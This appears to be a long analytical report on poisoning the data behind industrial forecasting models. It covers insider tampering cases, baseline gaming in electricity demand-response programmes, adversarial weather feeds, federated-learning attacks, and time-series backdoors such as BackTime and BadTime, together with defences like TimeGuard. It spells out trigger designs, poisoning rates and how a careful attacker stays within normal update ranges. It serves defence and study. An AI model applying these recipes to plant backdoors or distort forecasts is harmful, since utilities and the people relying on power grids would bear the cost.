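Some companies pay outside workers to label their data. Hershkovitz cites research on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. He infers that a coordinated 3% to 5% of labellers could significantly change a model. Both figures are based on anonymous online workers rather than trained technicians, but in the pump example, one technician who happened to handle the right three repairs would be enough.

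*Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, Idaho National Laboratory, 2022) describes a fictional contractor who swaps "normal" and "abnormal" labels at a nuclear plant to take revenge on a former boss. The retrained models report failures all over the plant, which shuts down. Staff then check the physical equipment and find that the alarms are false. This contractor wants a visible disaster, but an insider who only wanted the model to miss failures would give staff no alarms to check.

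### Three real cases

The closest real case to an insider sabotaging a model comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. TechNode (2024) reports that the company accused a former doctoral intern of tampering with the code of a model training project in June and July 2024, out of dissatisfaction with how it allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August and sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). It said the tampering disrupted one research project but no official ones. According to Fortune (2024), social media users put the damage much higher, at up to $10 million.

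The court had not yet heard these allegations when TechNode reported them. Insurance Journal (2024) describes the alleged target as the infrastructure for training a large language model. That would be sabotage of training, but it would be data poisoning only if the altered code also changed the training data.

In its *Complaint* (2018), Tesla accused Martin Tripp, a technician at its Nevada battery factory, of writing a program that hacked the factory's manufacturing software and exported its data. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told staff that an employee had committed sabotage and made direct changes to that software. But the complaint accused Tripp of falsifying only information he sent to outsiders, not the factory's production data.

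The court record in *Tesla, Inc. v. Tripp* (2020) describes a leak. The US District Court for the District of Nevada described the alleged wrongdoing as gathering information and sharing it with a reporter without permission. Tripp admitted writing custom database queries to retrieve data for reports on scrap. The judge found Elon Musk's remark about code changes "perhaps not precisely true" but accurate in its gist, and rejected Tripp's defamation claim. Burnson (2020) reports in *Ex-Tesla employee who tussled with Elon Musk must pay up* that, under a proposed settlement, Tripp agreed to pay $400,000 and admitted violating trade secret laws and confidentiality agreements.

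Kobe Steel, a Japanese metals manufacturer, admitted in *Key Facts Revealed by the Independent Investigation Committee’s Investigation* (2018) that some employees had altered inspection data to meet customers' specifications. Others had invented test results for products that nobody had measured. A Tokyo court fined the company 100 million yen in 2019. The court found that three plants had sent customers about 300 false certificates in a year, and prosecutors said the practice had gone on for more than 40 years (The Japan Times, 2019).

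Kobe Steel's false data was meant to get products past customers' specifications, not to influence a model. But a manufacturer might well train a model on decades of inspection records to predict product quality from furnace temperatures and rolling speeds. If those records were falsified like Kobe Steel's, the model would learn that some settings produce good metal when they don't.

| Case | Status | What the insiders changed | Was a model the target? | Data poisoning? |
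|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Alleged | Training code | Yes | Not on the facts alleged |
| Tesla, 2018 | Leak admitted | No factory data, as far as the court record shows | No | No |
| Kobe Steel, to 2017 | Admitted, and proved in court for about 300 certificates | Inspection and test records | No | No, but contamination if a model learns from them |

None of the three shows an insider poisoning an operational forecasting model. Hershkovitz's April 2026 report presents four representative cases of data poisoning, none of which involves an industrial insider. But companies have little reason to publicise such incidents, and those that never compare their labels with other records may not notice them.

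### Malice, pressure and carelessness

The three wrong codes in the pump example could have very different causes. A technician who enters them so that the plant will miss failures, knowing that the model learns from work orders, is poisoning the data.

A maintenance manager might enter the same codes to meet a target of no more than four breakdowns a year. Like inspection readings invented for an auditor, these codes would be contamination, not poisoning. Kobe Steel's staff were under similar pressure. The Japan Times (2017) reports that the company's internal investigation blamed the need to meet delivery dates. The company later admitted that it had accepted more orders than it had the capacity to produce.

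A technician in a hurry might pick the first code on the list, which would be a data-quality failure. Such carelessness can do as much harm as the saboteur because the errors are concentrated in work orders, where failures are recorded, rather than spread randomly across all 12,000 records. If technicians miscode one failure in five, an average of three of the 15 vibration failures will disappear, and the estimated risk again falls to 48%.

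An insider can poison training data without wanting to harm the company. Suppose technicians are tired of inspections they consider pointless, and start recording "no fault found" without looking so that the model will trigger fewer inspections. This is poisoning, even if they believe the model is wrong, because they are deliberately changing training data to change how the model behaves later.

Motive also affects how visible the damage is. According to Hershkovitz, insiders with a grievance tend to cause obvious errors, while those recruited by a foreign state, a rival company or criminals plant subtle weaknesses meant to last. This is only a tendency, and an aggrieved employee who wants to keep the job also has good reason to be subtle.

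### What approval and change logs can catch

Under two-person approval, a change takes effect only after a second authorised person accepts it. This works best for changes that are few and powerful, such as edits to cleaning scripts, selection rules and tag formulas. The rule that deleted loads above 1,050 MW might be a single line of code. A reviewer who asked for a list of the deleted hours would see that they all fell on hot afternoons.

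A second person's approval does much less when that person already tolerates the falsification. At Kobe Steel, an outside investigation found that more than 40 managers had known about the faked data, according to Insurance Journal (2018). BBC's *Kobe Steel scandal* reports that at least two directors also knew. A second signature from any of these people would have made the false records look more reliable.

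A second person can also sign off on work without checking it. In another of Spirito and colleagues' invented stories, a tired maintenance worker plugs the wrong tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. A certified observer signs off on the job, and so does their boss, who was talking to a colleague at the time. The worker later discovers the mistake and falsifies live readings to hide the leak.

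Tesla's investigators started from details in the published articles and used the manufacturing system's audit logs to identify Tripp as the possible source of the leak. Those logs helped because they recorded what people looked up. To investigate poisoning, a company needs a change log that records which account altered what and when, preferably with the old values.

An account name doesn't prove who used the account. The contractor in the label story uses a colleague's access, and the log shows only the team's shared account. Tesla's complaint also alleged that Tripp had put software on three colleagues' computers so that they would take the blame.

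To stop insiders from rewriting the log itself, NSA recommends a signed, append-only record of changes. Whoever revises the data signs the revision, and the system stores it as a new entry beside the old one. Each training run should start by verifying the database's certificate and stop if the check fails. These measures make it hard to change a record secretly, but a technician can still enter a false failure code and sign it with a valid signature.

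| What happens | Two-person approval | Change log |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer adds a selection rule | Can catch it if the reviewer checks which records disappear | Shows the account and time |
| An administrator backfills old readings | Can catch it if the reviewer asks for evidence | Shows the account and, if kept, the old values |
| A technician enters a false code on a new work order | Catches it only if the approver checks the repair | Shows a normal new entry |
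| A technician never files the work order | Has nothing to review | Has nothing to show |
| Two colleagues falsify a record together | Misses it | Shows both accounts |
| Someone borrows a colleague's login | May catch the change | Points to the wrong person |

As a remedy, Kobe Steel planned to eliminate data entry by one person alone as far as possible. Kobe Steel (2019) put its investment in quality at about 6 billion yen, including equipment that records test results automatically. Automatic recording works for a measurement such as the strength of a metal sheet, provided that someone checks the people who configure the equipment. Failure codes are harder to automate because a technician has to judge why a machine broke.

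For those codes, the plant can compare work orders with records that other people keep. A planned replacement should appear in the maintenance schedule, and an emergency order for a bearing suggests a breakdown. The historian shows whether the pump stopped suddenly. These comparisons can also reveal repairs that nobody entered. Because failures are rare, each false label does more damage, but there are also fewer jobs to check. If the plant had 20 failures and 60 planned replacements in five years, that is only 16 jobs a year.

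## Can outside data feeds and customers corrupt a forecast?

Forecasting models often depend on outside data. The example utility buys temperature forecasts, and its large customers send it their production plans. A port might predict arrivals from ship positions, and a power plant might plan its output from market prices. A plant can't inspect a weather service's thermometers the way it can check its technicians' work orders against its own maintenance schedule. Unlike a downloaded dataset, a feed also keeps changing, so a source that was accurate when the utility signed the contract can become inaccurate years later.

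### Feeds without visible instruments

If the export meter looks wrong, the utility can send someone to examine it. When the utility buys temperature data, it may see only a number, a place and a time for each reading. The vendor may have switched to another weather station or filled a gap with an estimate without telling anyone. If someone tampered with a thermometer, as may have happened at the Paris airport, the vendor would pass on the false reading in good faith.

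Buying from several vendors helps only if they have different sources. Suppose a utility buys temperature readings from three vendors and uses the middle value. The true temperature is 30 °C, and someone makes one station read 34. If each vendor has its own station, they might report 34, 30 and 31, and the utility uses 31. If two vendors resell data from the altered station, they report 34, 34 and 30, and the utility uses 34. If load rises by 20 MW per degree, the forecast is 20 MW too high in the first case and 80 MW too high in the second.

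The utility can look for shared sources by comparing each feed with the utility's own thermometer. Two feeds probably share a source if they have the same gaps and their errors match to a tenth of a degree. Errors that only rise and fall together are weaker evidence, because an unexpected cold front misleads every forecaster.

Sherman (2025) argues in *Securing data in the AI supply chain* that access controls and encryption do not adequately protect against poisoned training data. He recommends filtering the data and making sure that suppliers have proper security. His argument applies more to outside feeds than to a historian, where limits on write access stop many attackers. A utility's access rules apply only within its own network, so for outside data it depends on its contracts, which could require vendors to name their sources and announce any changes.

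Tracking data has a similar weakness. Ships broadcast their own positions by radio, so a tracking company may repeat whatever a ship's transmitter reports. A truck's tracker shows its own location, which may not be the cargo's.

An accurate price feed can still mislead a forecasting model, because traders can manipulate the price itself. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, settled such a case with Constellation Energy Commodities Group in March 2012. According to FERC, the company had traded electricity in New York and New England to move prices that its financial contracts depended on. It agreed to pay a $135 million penalty and give up $110 million. Any model trained on prices from the period of that trading would have learned from the distorted prices, even though the trades weren't aimed at a forecasting model.

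Production plans are easier to check, because the utility's own meter later records what the customer used. A model can learn to subtract 20 MW if a factory overstates every plan by that amount, but it can't identify in advance which plans to correct if the factory overstates only a few chosen ones.

### False weather in a Swiss load forecast

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, tested how far false weather data could distort a load forecast. They trained three neural networks on Switzerland's hourly load and an online service's weather forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel. The data ran from January 2015 to May 2017, and they held back 20% for validation and testing.

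The simulated attacker could change only the temperatures, by at most 4 °F (2.2 °C) each, and didn't know the model's parameters. In one version, the attacker trained a substitute model on past load and weather, worked out which temperature changes misled it most, and used them against the real model. Both models had the same training data, and Chen and colleagues say the attack could be weaker if the substitute were trained on different data. In the other version, the attacker sent the real model slightly different temperatures and watched how its forecasts changed. That requires access to the model, which an attacker might get if the utility buys its forecasts from an online service.

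| Model | Error with true data | Error using a substitute model | Error using queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network, which reads the hours in order | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network with a longer memory | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

For comparison, adding 2.2 °C to the temperature in the example utility's straight-line model would raise an 800 MW forecast by 44 MW, or 5.5%. The Swiss forecasts may have been easier to distort because the models used temperatures from many hours and several cities, and the attacker could raise or lower each one, whichever distorted the forecast more. Even changes of at most 1 °F shifted some hourly forecasts by over 500 MW, when Switzerland's load was usually between 6,500 and 9,500 MW.

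Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to run a simulated grid with seven generators. When the forecasts were too high, the operator started generators it didn't need. On some days this added roughly $290,000 to $360,000, which is four to five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000, or 17% to 21% of a normal day's cost.

Forecasts that were too low did more harm, because too few generators were ready. In a ten-week test with temperature changes of up to 4 °F, the operator had to cut off some customers on 27% of days when the attacker used a substitute model and 31% when the attacker used queries.

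A second study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), added power lines with limited capacity. With true data, the simulated operator never had to cut anyone's power. On a small grid with 14 connection points, an attacker who distorted the forecast for one point caused cuts on more than 40 of 122 days. An attacker who knew the grid's layout and could target several points and change temperature data by up to 5 °F caused cuts on more than 100 days.

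These rates probably overstate the danger to a real grid. The simulated operator could use only the generators it had scheduled the day before, with a 3% reserve. A real operator can also revise its forecast during the day, start fast generators or import power. The researchers also assumed that the attacker could alter the weather data, and did not break into a weather service themselves. They recommend checks for abnormal data and statistical methods that resist false values. But a 4 °F error in a day-ahead temperature forecast may look like an ordinary mistake.

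### When false temperatures enter training

Both studies tested prediction-time manipulation, because the researchers trained the models on true records and falsified only the temperatures they fed to the finished models.

The same false values enter training only if the utility trains on its old weather forecasts. The utility has good reason to do this, because the model will run on imperfect forecasts, and training on old ones helps set how much weight it gives them.

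A constant error in a feed may not harm forecasts until someone corrects it. Suppose a feed overstates every temperature by 2 °C throughout the training period. On a day that is actually 12 °C above average, the feed shows 14, and the load is 1,040 MW. The model learns to associate 14 with 1,040, so its forecasts stay accurate as long as the feed stays wrong. When someone corrects the feed, it shows 12 on such a day and the model forecasts 1,000 MW, 40 MW too low. An honest vendor who repairs a faulty station would cause the same error.

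Researchers have tested attacks on this kind of training data. Liang and colleagues attacked temperature history, and Agah and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Zhu and colleagues poisoned the environmental data used to predict a power plant's output. Zhu's team altered the data as it arrived, which takes less computing than planning the whole attack in advance.

### Customers who raise their own baseline

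Grid operators sometimes pay large customers to use less electricity when demand or prices are high, an arrangement called demand response. The payment depends on how much the customer would have used otherwise, which can't be metered, so the operator estimates it from the customer's past use. This estimate, called a baseline, is a simple forecast. A customer that uses more electricity beforehand raises its baseline and therefore its later payments.

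Two paper mills in Maine did this in 2007. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) with one of them, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, explains the rules of the programme, which the grid operator ISO New England ran. The first baseline $B$ was the customer's average hourly use of grid power between 7 AM and 6 PM on five working days:

$$B = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{d=1}^{5} L_d, \qquad \text{hourly payment} = p \times (B - L)$$

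Here $L_d$ is the average metered load on baseline day $d$, $L$ is the metered load in a later hour, and $p$ is the price per megawatt-hour. With a baseline of 19 MW and a metered load of 16 MW, the customer was paid for a 3 MW reduction.

Lincoln's mill needed about 20 MW. It bought most of this from the grid and produced some with its own generator. On each of the five baseline days in late July 2007, Lincoln turned the generator down by 3 MW shortly before 7 AM and back up just after 6 PM. The extra grid power cost about $10,000. Lincoln then ran the generator as usual, so its normal grid use looked like a reduction from the baseline.

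The meters could be perfectly accurate throughout. The table compares two imaginary mills, one that really saves power and one that copies Lincoln's method.

| | Honest mill | Mill that inflates its baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use of grid power | 19 MW | 16 MW |
| Metered use on baseline days | 19 MW | 19 MW |
| Metered use afterwards | 16 MW | 16 MW |
| Reduction the operator pays for | 3 MW | 3 MW |
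| Real reduction | 3 MW | 0 MW |

Both mills have the same meter readings from the first baseline day onwards, so testing the meters would not tell the mills apart. An investigator needs other evidence, such as readings from before the baseline period or the generator's log.

The programme updated baselines with newer readings, which should soon have removed the inflation, but it left out every day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to reduce power use. That rule protects honest customers, who would otherwise lower their own baselines each time they saved power. It also let Lincoln keep its baseline high by making an offer almost every working day, nearly always at the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The offers in effect blocked most of the retraining that would have corrected the five days of data Lincoln had poisoned.

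If the operator had instead averaged the last five working days, with no exclusions, the second mill's false reduction would have shrunk from 3 MW on the first day to 2.4 MW on the second and zero on the sixth. Lincoln's payments continued for six months, until ISO New England raised the minimum price to $121 in February 2008.

The other mill, Rumford Paper, did the same on a larger scale. It needed about 95 MW and normally made nearly all of it with its own generator. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), Rumford cut the generator's output by 30 to 40 MW during the baseline period. It paid $120,000 for replacement power and expected to recover that within a week. New England's electricity customers paid $3.3 million for reductions that never happened.

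Richard Silkman, an energy consultant, had proposed the plan. Rumford's senior managers repeatedly asked his firm whether the plan was legitimate, and the firm told them it was. In November 2020, FERC approved a settlement in which Silkman and the firm agreed to pay penalties of $600,000 and $708,159.

A baseline can also depend on just a few hours. Enerwise, a company that enrols customers in demand response, used a method that compared a customer's load during a grid emergency with its load in the two hours before. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), staff at one customer, the Maryland Stadium Authority, testified that Enerwise had told them to turn on everything they could before such events. On September 24, 2010, the grid operator PJM announced an emergency that would begin two hours later. Witnesses then saw the lights come on at the Camden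 Yards baseball park in Baltimore, adding demand as the grid was running short, although the Orioles had no home game that day.

The largest of the four cases involved Linde, which separates oxygen, nitrogen and argon from air at an Indiana site that can draw 330 MW. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) with Linde and its utility, NIPSCO, describes how Linde used MISO's demand-response programme. MISO calculated baselines from the previous 45 days and normally excluded days with accepted offers. Linde worked out that seven days of high use would set its baseline for the next 38. From 2020, it ran some equipment solely to use more electricity and released the resulting gases into the air.

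| Company | What raised the baseline | Penalty | Money to give back | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumford Paper | 30–40 MW extra for five days | $10 million | $2.8 million | March 2013 |
| Enerwise | Stadium equipment switched on before events | $780,000 | $20,726 plus interest | June 2013 |
| Lincoln Paper and Tissue | 3 MW extra for five days | $5 million | $379,016 | June 2016 |
| Linde and NIPSCO | About a week of high use at a time | $10.5 million | $56.2 million | January 2024 |

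All these companies accepted the stated facts without admitting or denying breaking the rules. Both paper mills were bankrupt when they settled. FERC accepted about $3 million in total from Rumford and left Lincoln's payment to the bankruptcy court. Enerwise's penalty also covered a separate problem with unreliable backup generators, which was the source of the $20,726. PJM noticed the stadium's odd consumption before it paid anything for the inflated reductions of 2010.

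Apart from the generator problem, these cases are closer to data poisoning than any of the insider cases, because the customers meant to change a forecast. However, a baseline is only an average, used mainly to calculate payments. It can still affect operations if the grid operator counts on reductions that don't exist. Constellation NewEnergy, which had enrolled both mills in the programme, raised this concern in a January 2008 letter to its customers.

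Like the factory in the earlier example, such a customer can also distort an ordinary load forecast. If a customer of the example utility uses 100 MW more for seven days out of every 45, its extra use averages about 16 MW. A model that learned only this average would forecast 84 MW too low in the high weeks and 16 MW too high the rest of the time. A model that also uses recent load would be more accurate once a day or so had passed after each change.

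Prices can depend on customers' behaviour too. Agah and colleagues describe an experiment by Gunn and colleagues (2022) on software that learns to set electricity prices for profit. Poisoning the software's training data could stop it from learning, make it lose money or raise peak demand.

Market officials have responded to baseline schemes with new rules. RTO Insider's *IMM Presses MISO for New Rules After DR Market Gaming* (2023) reports that MISO's independent market monitor suggested minimum offer prices after a steel mill gamed the programme. The monitor also wanted customers to attest to how much power they expected to use. Investigators could at least compare a false statement with the customer's production records.

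MISO later proposed stricter tests of whether customers can cut their demand, which RTO Insider's *ER25-2845* describes as an effort to deflect fraud. FERC accepted the tests on November 17, 2025, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts MISO's Revised Demand Resource Real Power Testing Requirements* (2025). Tests can expose customers that can't reduce their load, but customers can also manipulate tests. The stadium in Baltimore raised its load before a test in August 2009, which made its reduction look larger than it was.

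### Partners who send updates instead of data

Several utilities can train a model together without showing each other their data. In federated learning, each partner trains a shared model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes in the model's parameters to a central server. The server averages these updates and sends the new model back to everyone. Agah and colleagues note that this suits load forecasting because customers are reluctant to share their consumption data. In its simplest form, the calculation is

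$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i$$

where $\theta$ stands for the current parameters, $n$ is the number of partners, and $\Delta_i$ is the update from partner $i$.

Averaging reduces the effect of false data. If an attacker alters one utility's historian enough to raise its slope by 0.97 MW per degree, and the nine other partners have clean data, the shared slope rises by only about 0.1 MW per degree. But the shared model depends on ten historians, each with its own staff and suppliers, and an attacker needs access to only one of them.

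A dishonest partner can invent an update without falsifying any readings. Suppose nine partners each send a change of +0.2 MW per degree and the tenth sends +10.2. The average is +1.2, six times what it should be. The server can't inspect the data behind the tenth update without giving up the privacy the partners wanted.

But the server can compare the updates with each other. If it uses the median instead of the average, the result in this example is +0.2, and the false update has no effect. Qureshi and colleagues (2022), whose work Agah and colleagues summarise, tested attacks on an LSTM load forecaster in which an attacker had taken over some of the partners and altered the updates they sent. They proposed spectral clustering as a defence. It groups similar updates so that the server can pick out the suspicious ones.

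Honest partners can send unusual updates. In a cold region with electric heating, load rises when the temperature falls, so a utility there might send an update that points the opposite way from everyone else's. If the server discards it, the shared model will forecast badly for that utility. A careful attacker can stay within the normal range. In the ten-partner example, an update of +0.5 would hardly stand out, though it would raise the average by only 0.03. Several partners working together could shift the average further, and the median would no longer help once they outnumbered the honest partners.

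## Can a downloaded dataset or pretrained model carry the attack?

A new wind farm has no history to train on, and a small utility may have only a year or two of usable load data. Their engineers might therefore train a model on a public dataset and then fine-tune it, which means adjusting it to their own meters. Or they might download a pretrained model and skip most of the training. Either way, the forecasts depend partly on readings that nobody at the company has seen.

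A company may not be able to see the data a pretrained model was trained on. In *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations*, Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2025) give several reasons why an auditor may have a model but not its training data, including limited permissions and training by a subcontractor. The NSA warns that bad data used to train one model can also compromise any later model built on that model.

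A downloaded dataset or pretrained model could have any of the problems a historian can have. It could also contain a backdoor that a chosen input pattern triggers.

### How a forecasting backdoor works

Suppose an attacker publishes a year of hourly loads for 100 grid zones, after tampering with the data for 30 of them. At chosen times, the attacker inserts a trigger by changing three consecutive readings by +10, −10 and +10 MW. The attacker then lowers the next six readings by 100 MW to create the target pattern. A model trained on the file learns to forecast this drop after the trigger. If the trigger later appears in live readings, the model's forecast will be 100 MW too low, and the utility may schedule too few generators.

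Researchers usually start a trigger at 3% of the time steps in 30% of the series. The 3% figure understates the tampering because each event in this example changes nine readings, so 27% of the readings in the attacked zones are false, or 8% of the whole file. The share of affected training examples is larger still, because the examples overlap. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Target Betrays the Trigger* that a changed stretch of $k$ readings enters $L + H + k - 1$ examples, where $L$ is the length of the input and $H$ the length of the forecast. If both are 12 hours, nine false readings enter 32 examples. If an event starts about every 33 hours, almost every example from an attacked zone contains at least one false reading.

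Obioma and colleagues also derive what the model learns. If training minimises squared error, the ideal forecast after a trigger is

$$f(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid X] + \mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid X]$$

where $X$ is an input that contains the trigger, $Y_0$ is the load that would really have followed, and $\Delta$ is the attacker's change to it. If the false drops vary between 80 and 120 MW and average 100, the model learns a drop of 100. Without a trigger there is no $\Delta$, and the forecast is the ordinary one.

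A test on clean data can therefore miss the backdoor. On test data from the same download, the backdoor would even improve the model's score, because the wobble precedes a recorded drop there too.

But poisoning sometimes reduces accuracy even on inputs without a trigger. On one dataset of electricity use, Obioma and colleagues found that poisoned models had an average error of 611 on these inputs, against 369 for models trained on the clean data. A utility with no clean copy of the data couldn't make this comparison and might conclude that the load was hard to forecast.

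### From short forecasts to costly decisions

The first backdoor attack on forecasting models was *BACKTIME* (2024). The attacker trains a substitute model, as in the Swiss experiment, and a second network that shapes each trigger to fit the surrounding data. Training alternates between the two, so the triggers gradually get better at steering the substitute. The attack worked on five real datasets.

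In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) reran the attack on traffic data from one set of road sensors. When the trigger was present, the models' forecasts missed the attacker's target by 14.2 on average. That error was smaller than the 17.6 by which the same models missed the true traffic on clean inputs.

BackTime handled forecasts of up to 12 steps. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the range to 720 steps, which is 30 days of hourly data. A short trigger tends to fade over long forecasts, so BadTime spread pieces of it across several related variables, each at the delay where that variable best predicts the target. It also used two kinds of poisoned example. In some, the true values already resembled the target pattern, which made the link between trigger and target easy to learn. In the rest, the true values were very different, so the model had to learn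 to predict the target from the trigger rather than from anything else in the input. On average, BadTime's forecasts came 57% closer to the target than BackTime's, while the error on clean inputs changed by less than 1%. The attack still worked with 1% of the training examples poisoned.

In both attacks, the target pattern normally starts at the beginning of the forecast. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker choose a different delay for each variable. In its example, an attacker inserts a trigger at about 6 PM so that the model predicts congestion on side roads at about 6:30, on a main highway at about 7, and around metro stations later in the evening.

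This attack looks weaker in the tests by Obioma and colleagues. Its trigger raised the share of forecasts near the attacker's target by 18.5 percentage points in poisoned models and by 20.7 points in models trained on clean data. Much of the effect therefore came from manipulating the input at prediction time, which requires no poisoning.

*Mind the Intention*, the June 2026 attack on local electricity grids, starts with how forecast errors affect the operator's decisions. A wrong forecast at 3 AM, when there is plenty of spare capacity, may cost nothing, so the attack first raises or lowers different parts of the forecast by up to 30% to find where an error does the most damage. It then searches past data for real stretches that would be especially costly if the model predicted them at the wrong time, and slightly adjusts one to increase the damage. Because the target is built from real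 data, it also looks plausible to an operator.

In the researchers' tests, it disrupted three grid-operation tasks more than the earlier attacks did. In one comparison, its forecasts deviated less than BackTime's but caused a larger operating loss. The attacker doesn't need to know the forecasting model's design, but does need to see how the operator's planning software responds to different forecasts, which few outsiders could.

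| Attack | Longest forecast | Usual amount of poisoning | What the attacker controls in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime, 2024 | 12 steps | 3% of time steps, 30% of variables | The data |
| BadTime, August 2025 | 720 steps | 10% of examples; 1% also worked | The data and the training process |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 12 steps | 3% of time steps, 30% of variables, as Obioma and colleagues ran it | The data |
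| *Mind the Intention*, June 2026 | Not comparable | Three of seven variables gave the full effect | The data, or the training of the model |

### Who could place the trigger?

A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears in live data. Nguyen and colleagues object that BadTime assumes "unrealistic control over all input variables", when those variables usually come from many separate sources. The current version of BadTime partly answers this objection by putting the trigger in only 30% of the variables by default, though in a dataset of 321 electricity customers that is still about 96 meters. Their other objection, that the attacker has to run the training, still applies, because BadTime assumes that the victim sends its data to an outside training service the attacker controls.

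The example utility forecasts at 2 PM, so a BackTime trigger would have to appear in the last few readings before then. Xiang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could tamper with a few sensors or smart meters, falsify their readings in transit, or break into a feed. Anyone who can do that can distort the day's forecast without a backdoor, but the backdoor increases the effect of a small change. In the example, a 10 MW fluctuation, which might pass as noise, produces a 100 MW error.

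The publisher of a dataset usually has no access to the plants that use it. A more plausible attacker is a vendor who supplies the pretrained model and also maintains the gateway, or someone who has broken into that vendor's systems. A large customer could place a trigger without tampering with any equipment, by turning its own machines up and down for three hours. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker could create a trigger on roads by controlling real traffic at an intersection.

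An attacker might also choose a trigger that occurs naturally. Kotowski and colleagues point out that someone who knows what a spacecraft's data looks like during a particular manoeuvre could teach the model to predict that the manoeuvre will keep repeating. In a factory, the trigger might be the start-up of a certain furnace. Nobody would have to set off the backdoor, but the attacker would lose control over when it activated.

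A backdoor planted through public data may also fail to work on a utility's own data. In the tests by Nguyen and by Obioma and their colleagues, the trigger appears in the same series that the attacker poisoned. A utility that trains on a public file and then forecasts its own zones has different meters with different typical loads. A 10 MW trigger learned from an 800 MW zone may have no effect in an 80 MW zone, and these tests don't measure how well a backdoor transfers to a different series.

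### Forty-five backdoored spacecraft models

The closest demonstration with a ready-made forecasting model comes from a competition that the European Space Agency (ESA) ran from May to August 2025. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) describe how they made the competition's models in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*. They first trained a clean model on 14 years of real measurements from an ESA mission, using three data channels and one reading every ten minutes. It had 12.7 million parameters and a design that ESA's operations centre is considering for real use. It forecast the next 400 readings from the previous 400, which cover almost three days.

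They then made 45 backdoored copies by fine-tuning. For each copy they chose a trigger 75 readings long, about half a day, and added it at regular intervals to a thirtieth of the data, roughly 50 to 60 times. They also fine-tuned on an equal amount of clean data to preserve the model's normal behaviour, and aimed to stop as soon as the model responded properly to the trigger. When the trigger appeared in the input, the finished model repeated it in the forecast. Otherwise it behaved almost exactly like the clean model. The researchers discarded triggers that the model didn't learn properly.

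The 217 competing teams had to reconstruct each trigger from the model alone, without the poisoned data. Their score was the average error as a fraction of the trigger's range. An answer with no trigger scored 0.173, and only half the teams did better. The winner scored 0.044.

One of the winner's steps used the fact that these models echo their triggers. If $\delta$ is a guess at the trigger, the change it causes in the forecast is

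$$G(\delta) = f(X + \delta) - f(X)$$

For the true trigger, $G(\delta)$ is nearly equal to $\delta$. The winner therefore repeatedly replaced each guess with the response it produced, which brought a good first guess closer to the true trigger. This wouldn't work on a backdoor whose target looks nothing like its trigger, as with the wobble and the drop.

The teams also had information that a utility would lack. They had the original clean model, the clean data and the length of the trigger, and they knew that the model would copy the trigger. An engineer checking an unfamiliar download may not even know whether it contains one. The search may also find patterns that no attacker planted. Kotowski and colleagues note that a model can learn a trigger-like response from a new sequence of spacecraft commands, so they want experts to inspect the results.

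Fine-tuning a downloaded model on the company's own clean data will not reliably remove a backdoor. In Obioma and colleagues' tests of BackTime, 79.5% of triggered forecasts landed closer to the attacker's target than to the truth. After they fine-tuned the model's last layer on clean data, 55.2% still did. Xiang and colleagues removed BadTime almost entirely by fine-tuning, but they needed half as much data as the original training set. A small utility that downloads a model because it has little data wouldn't have that much.

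Xiang and colleagues describe an earlier attack, BackTransfer, on models that classify time series instead of forecasting them. It hid triangular triggers in a pretrained model, and the backdoor carried over to later tasks. No published experiment appears to have poisoned the original training data of a large general-purpose forecasting model and then triggered the backdoor in a version that someone else had fine-tuned. There is also no public report of a company finding a backdoor in a forecasting model it had downloaded.

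### Finding the poison before or during training

A company that has the dataset as well as the finished model has better options. Nguyen and colleagues first adapted 13 defences from other fields, mostly image classification, and found that they did little unless the defender had some data known to be clean. Some judge each training example as a whole, so they miss 30 poisoned zones when the other 70 are clean. Others look for examples that the model learns unusually fast or slowly, but forecasting models learned poisoned and clean examples at about the same rate after the first few rounds of training.

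Their own defence, TimeGuard, judges every series separately and trains only on a pool of examples it trusts. To enter the first pool, an example has to pass two tests:

- A second model, trained to run time backwards, can reconstruct the example's past from its future. Attackers build the link from trigger to target in the forward direction only.
- The example isn't a near-copy of many others. Backdoors work best when the poisoned inputs closely resemble each other.

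The pool starts with at most 20% of the examples and grows to half of them, adding only examples that are both easy to forecast and unlike their neighbours. On the traffic data, TimeGuard increased the distance between BackTime's triggered forecasts and the attacker's target from 14.2 to 39.3, while the error on clean inputs rose only from 17.6 to 18.0. The best older defence reached a distance of 22.4 and needed clean data. TimeGuard did less well on data from electricity transformers, where the distance rose from 0.81 to 1.44 and the error on clean inputs grew by 14%.

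SafeTime, a defence by Obioma and colleagues (November 2026), looks for the false continuation and ignores the trigger. An attacker can disguise every trigger and vary every drop, but the drops must have something in common for the model to learn them.

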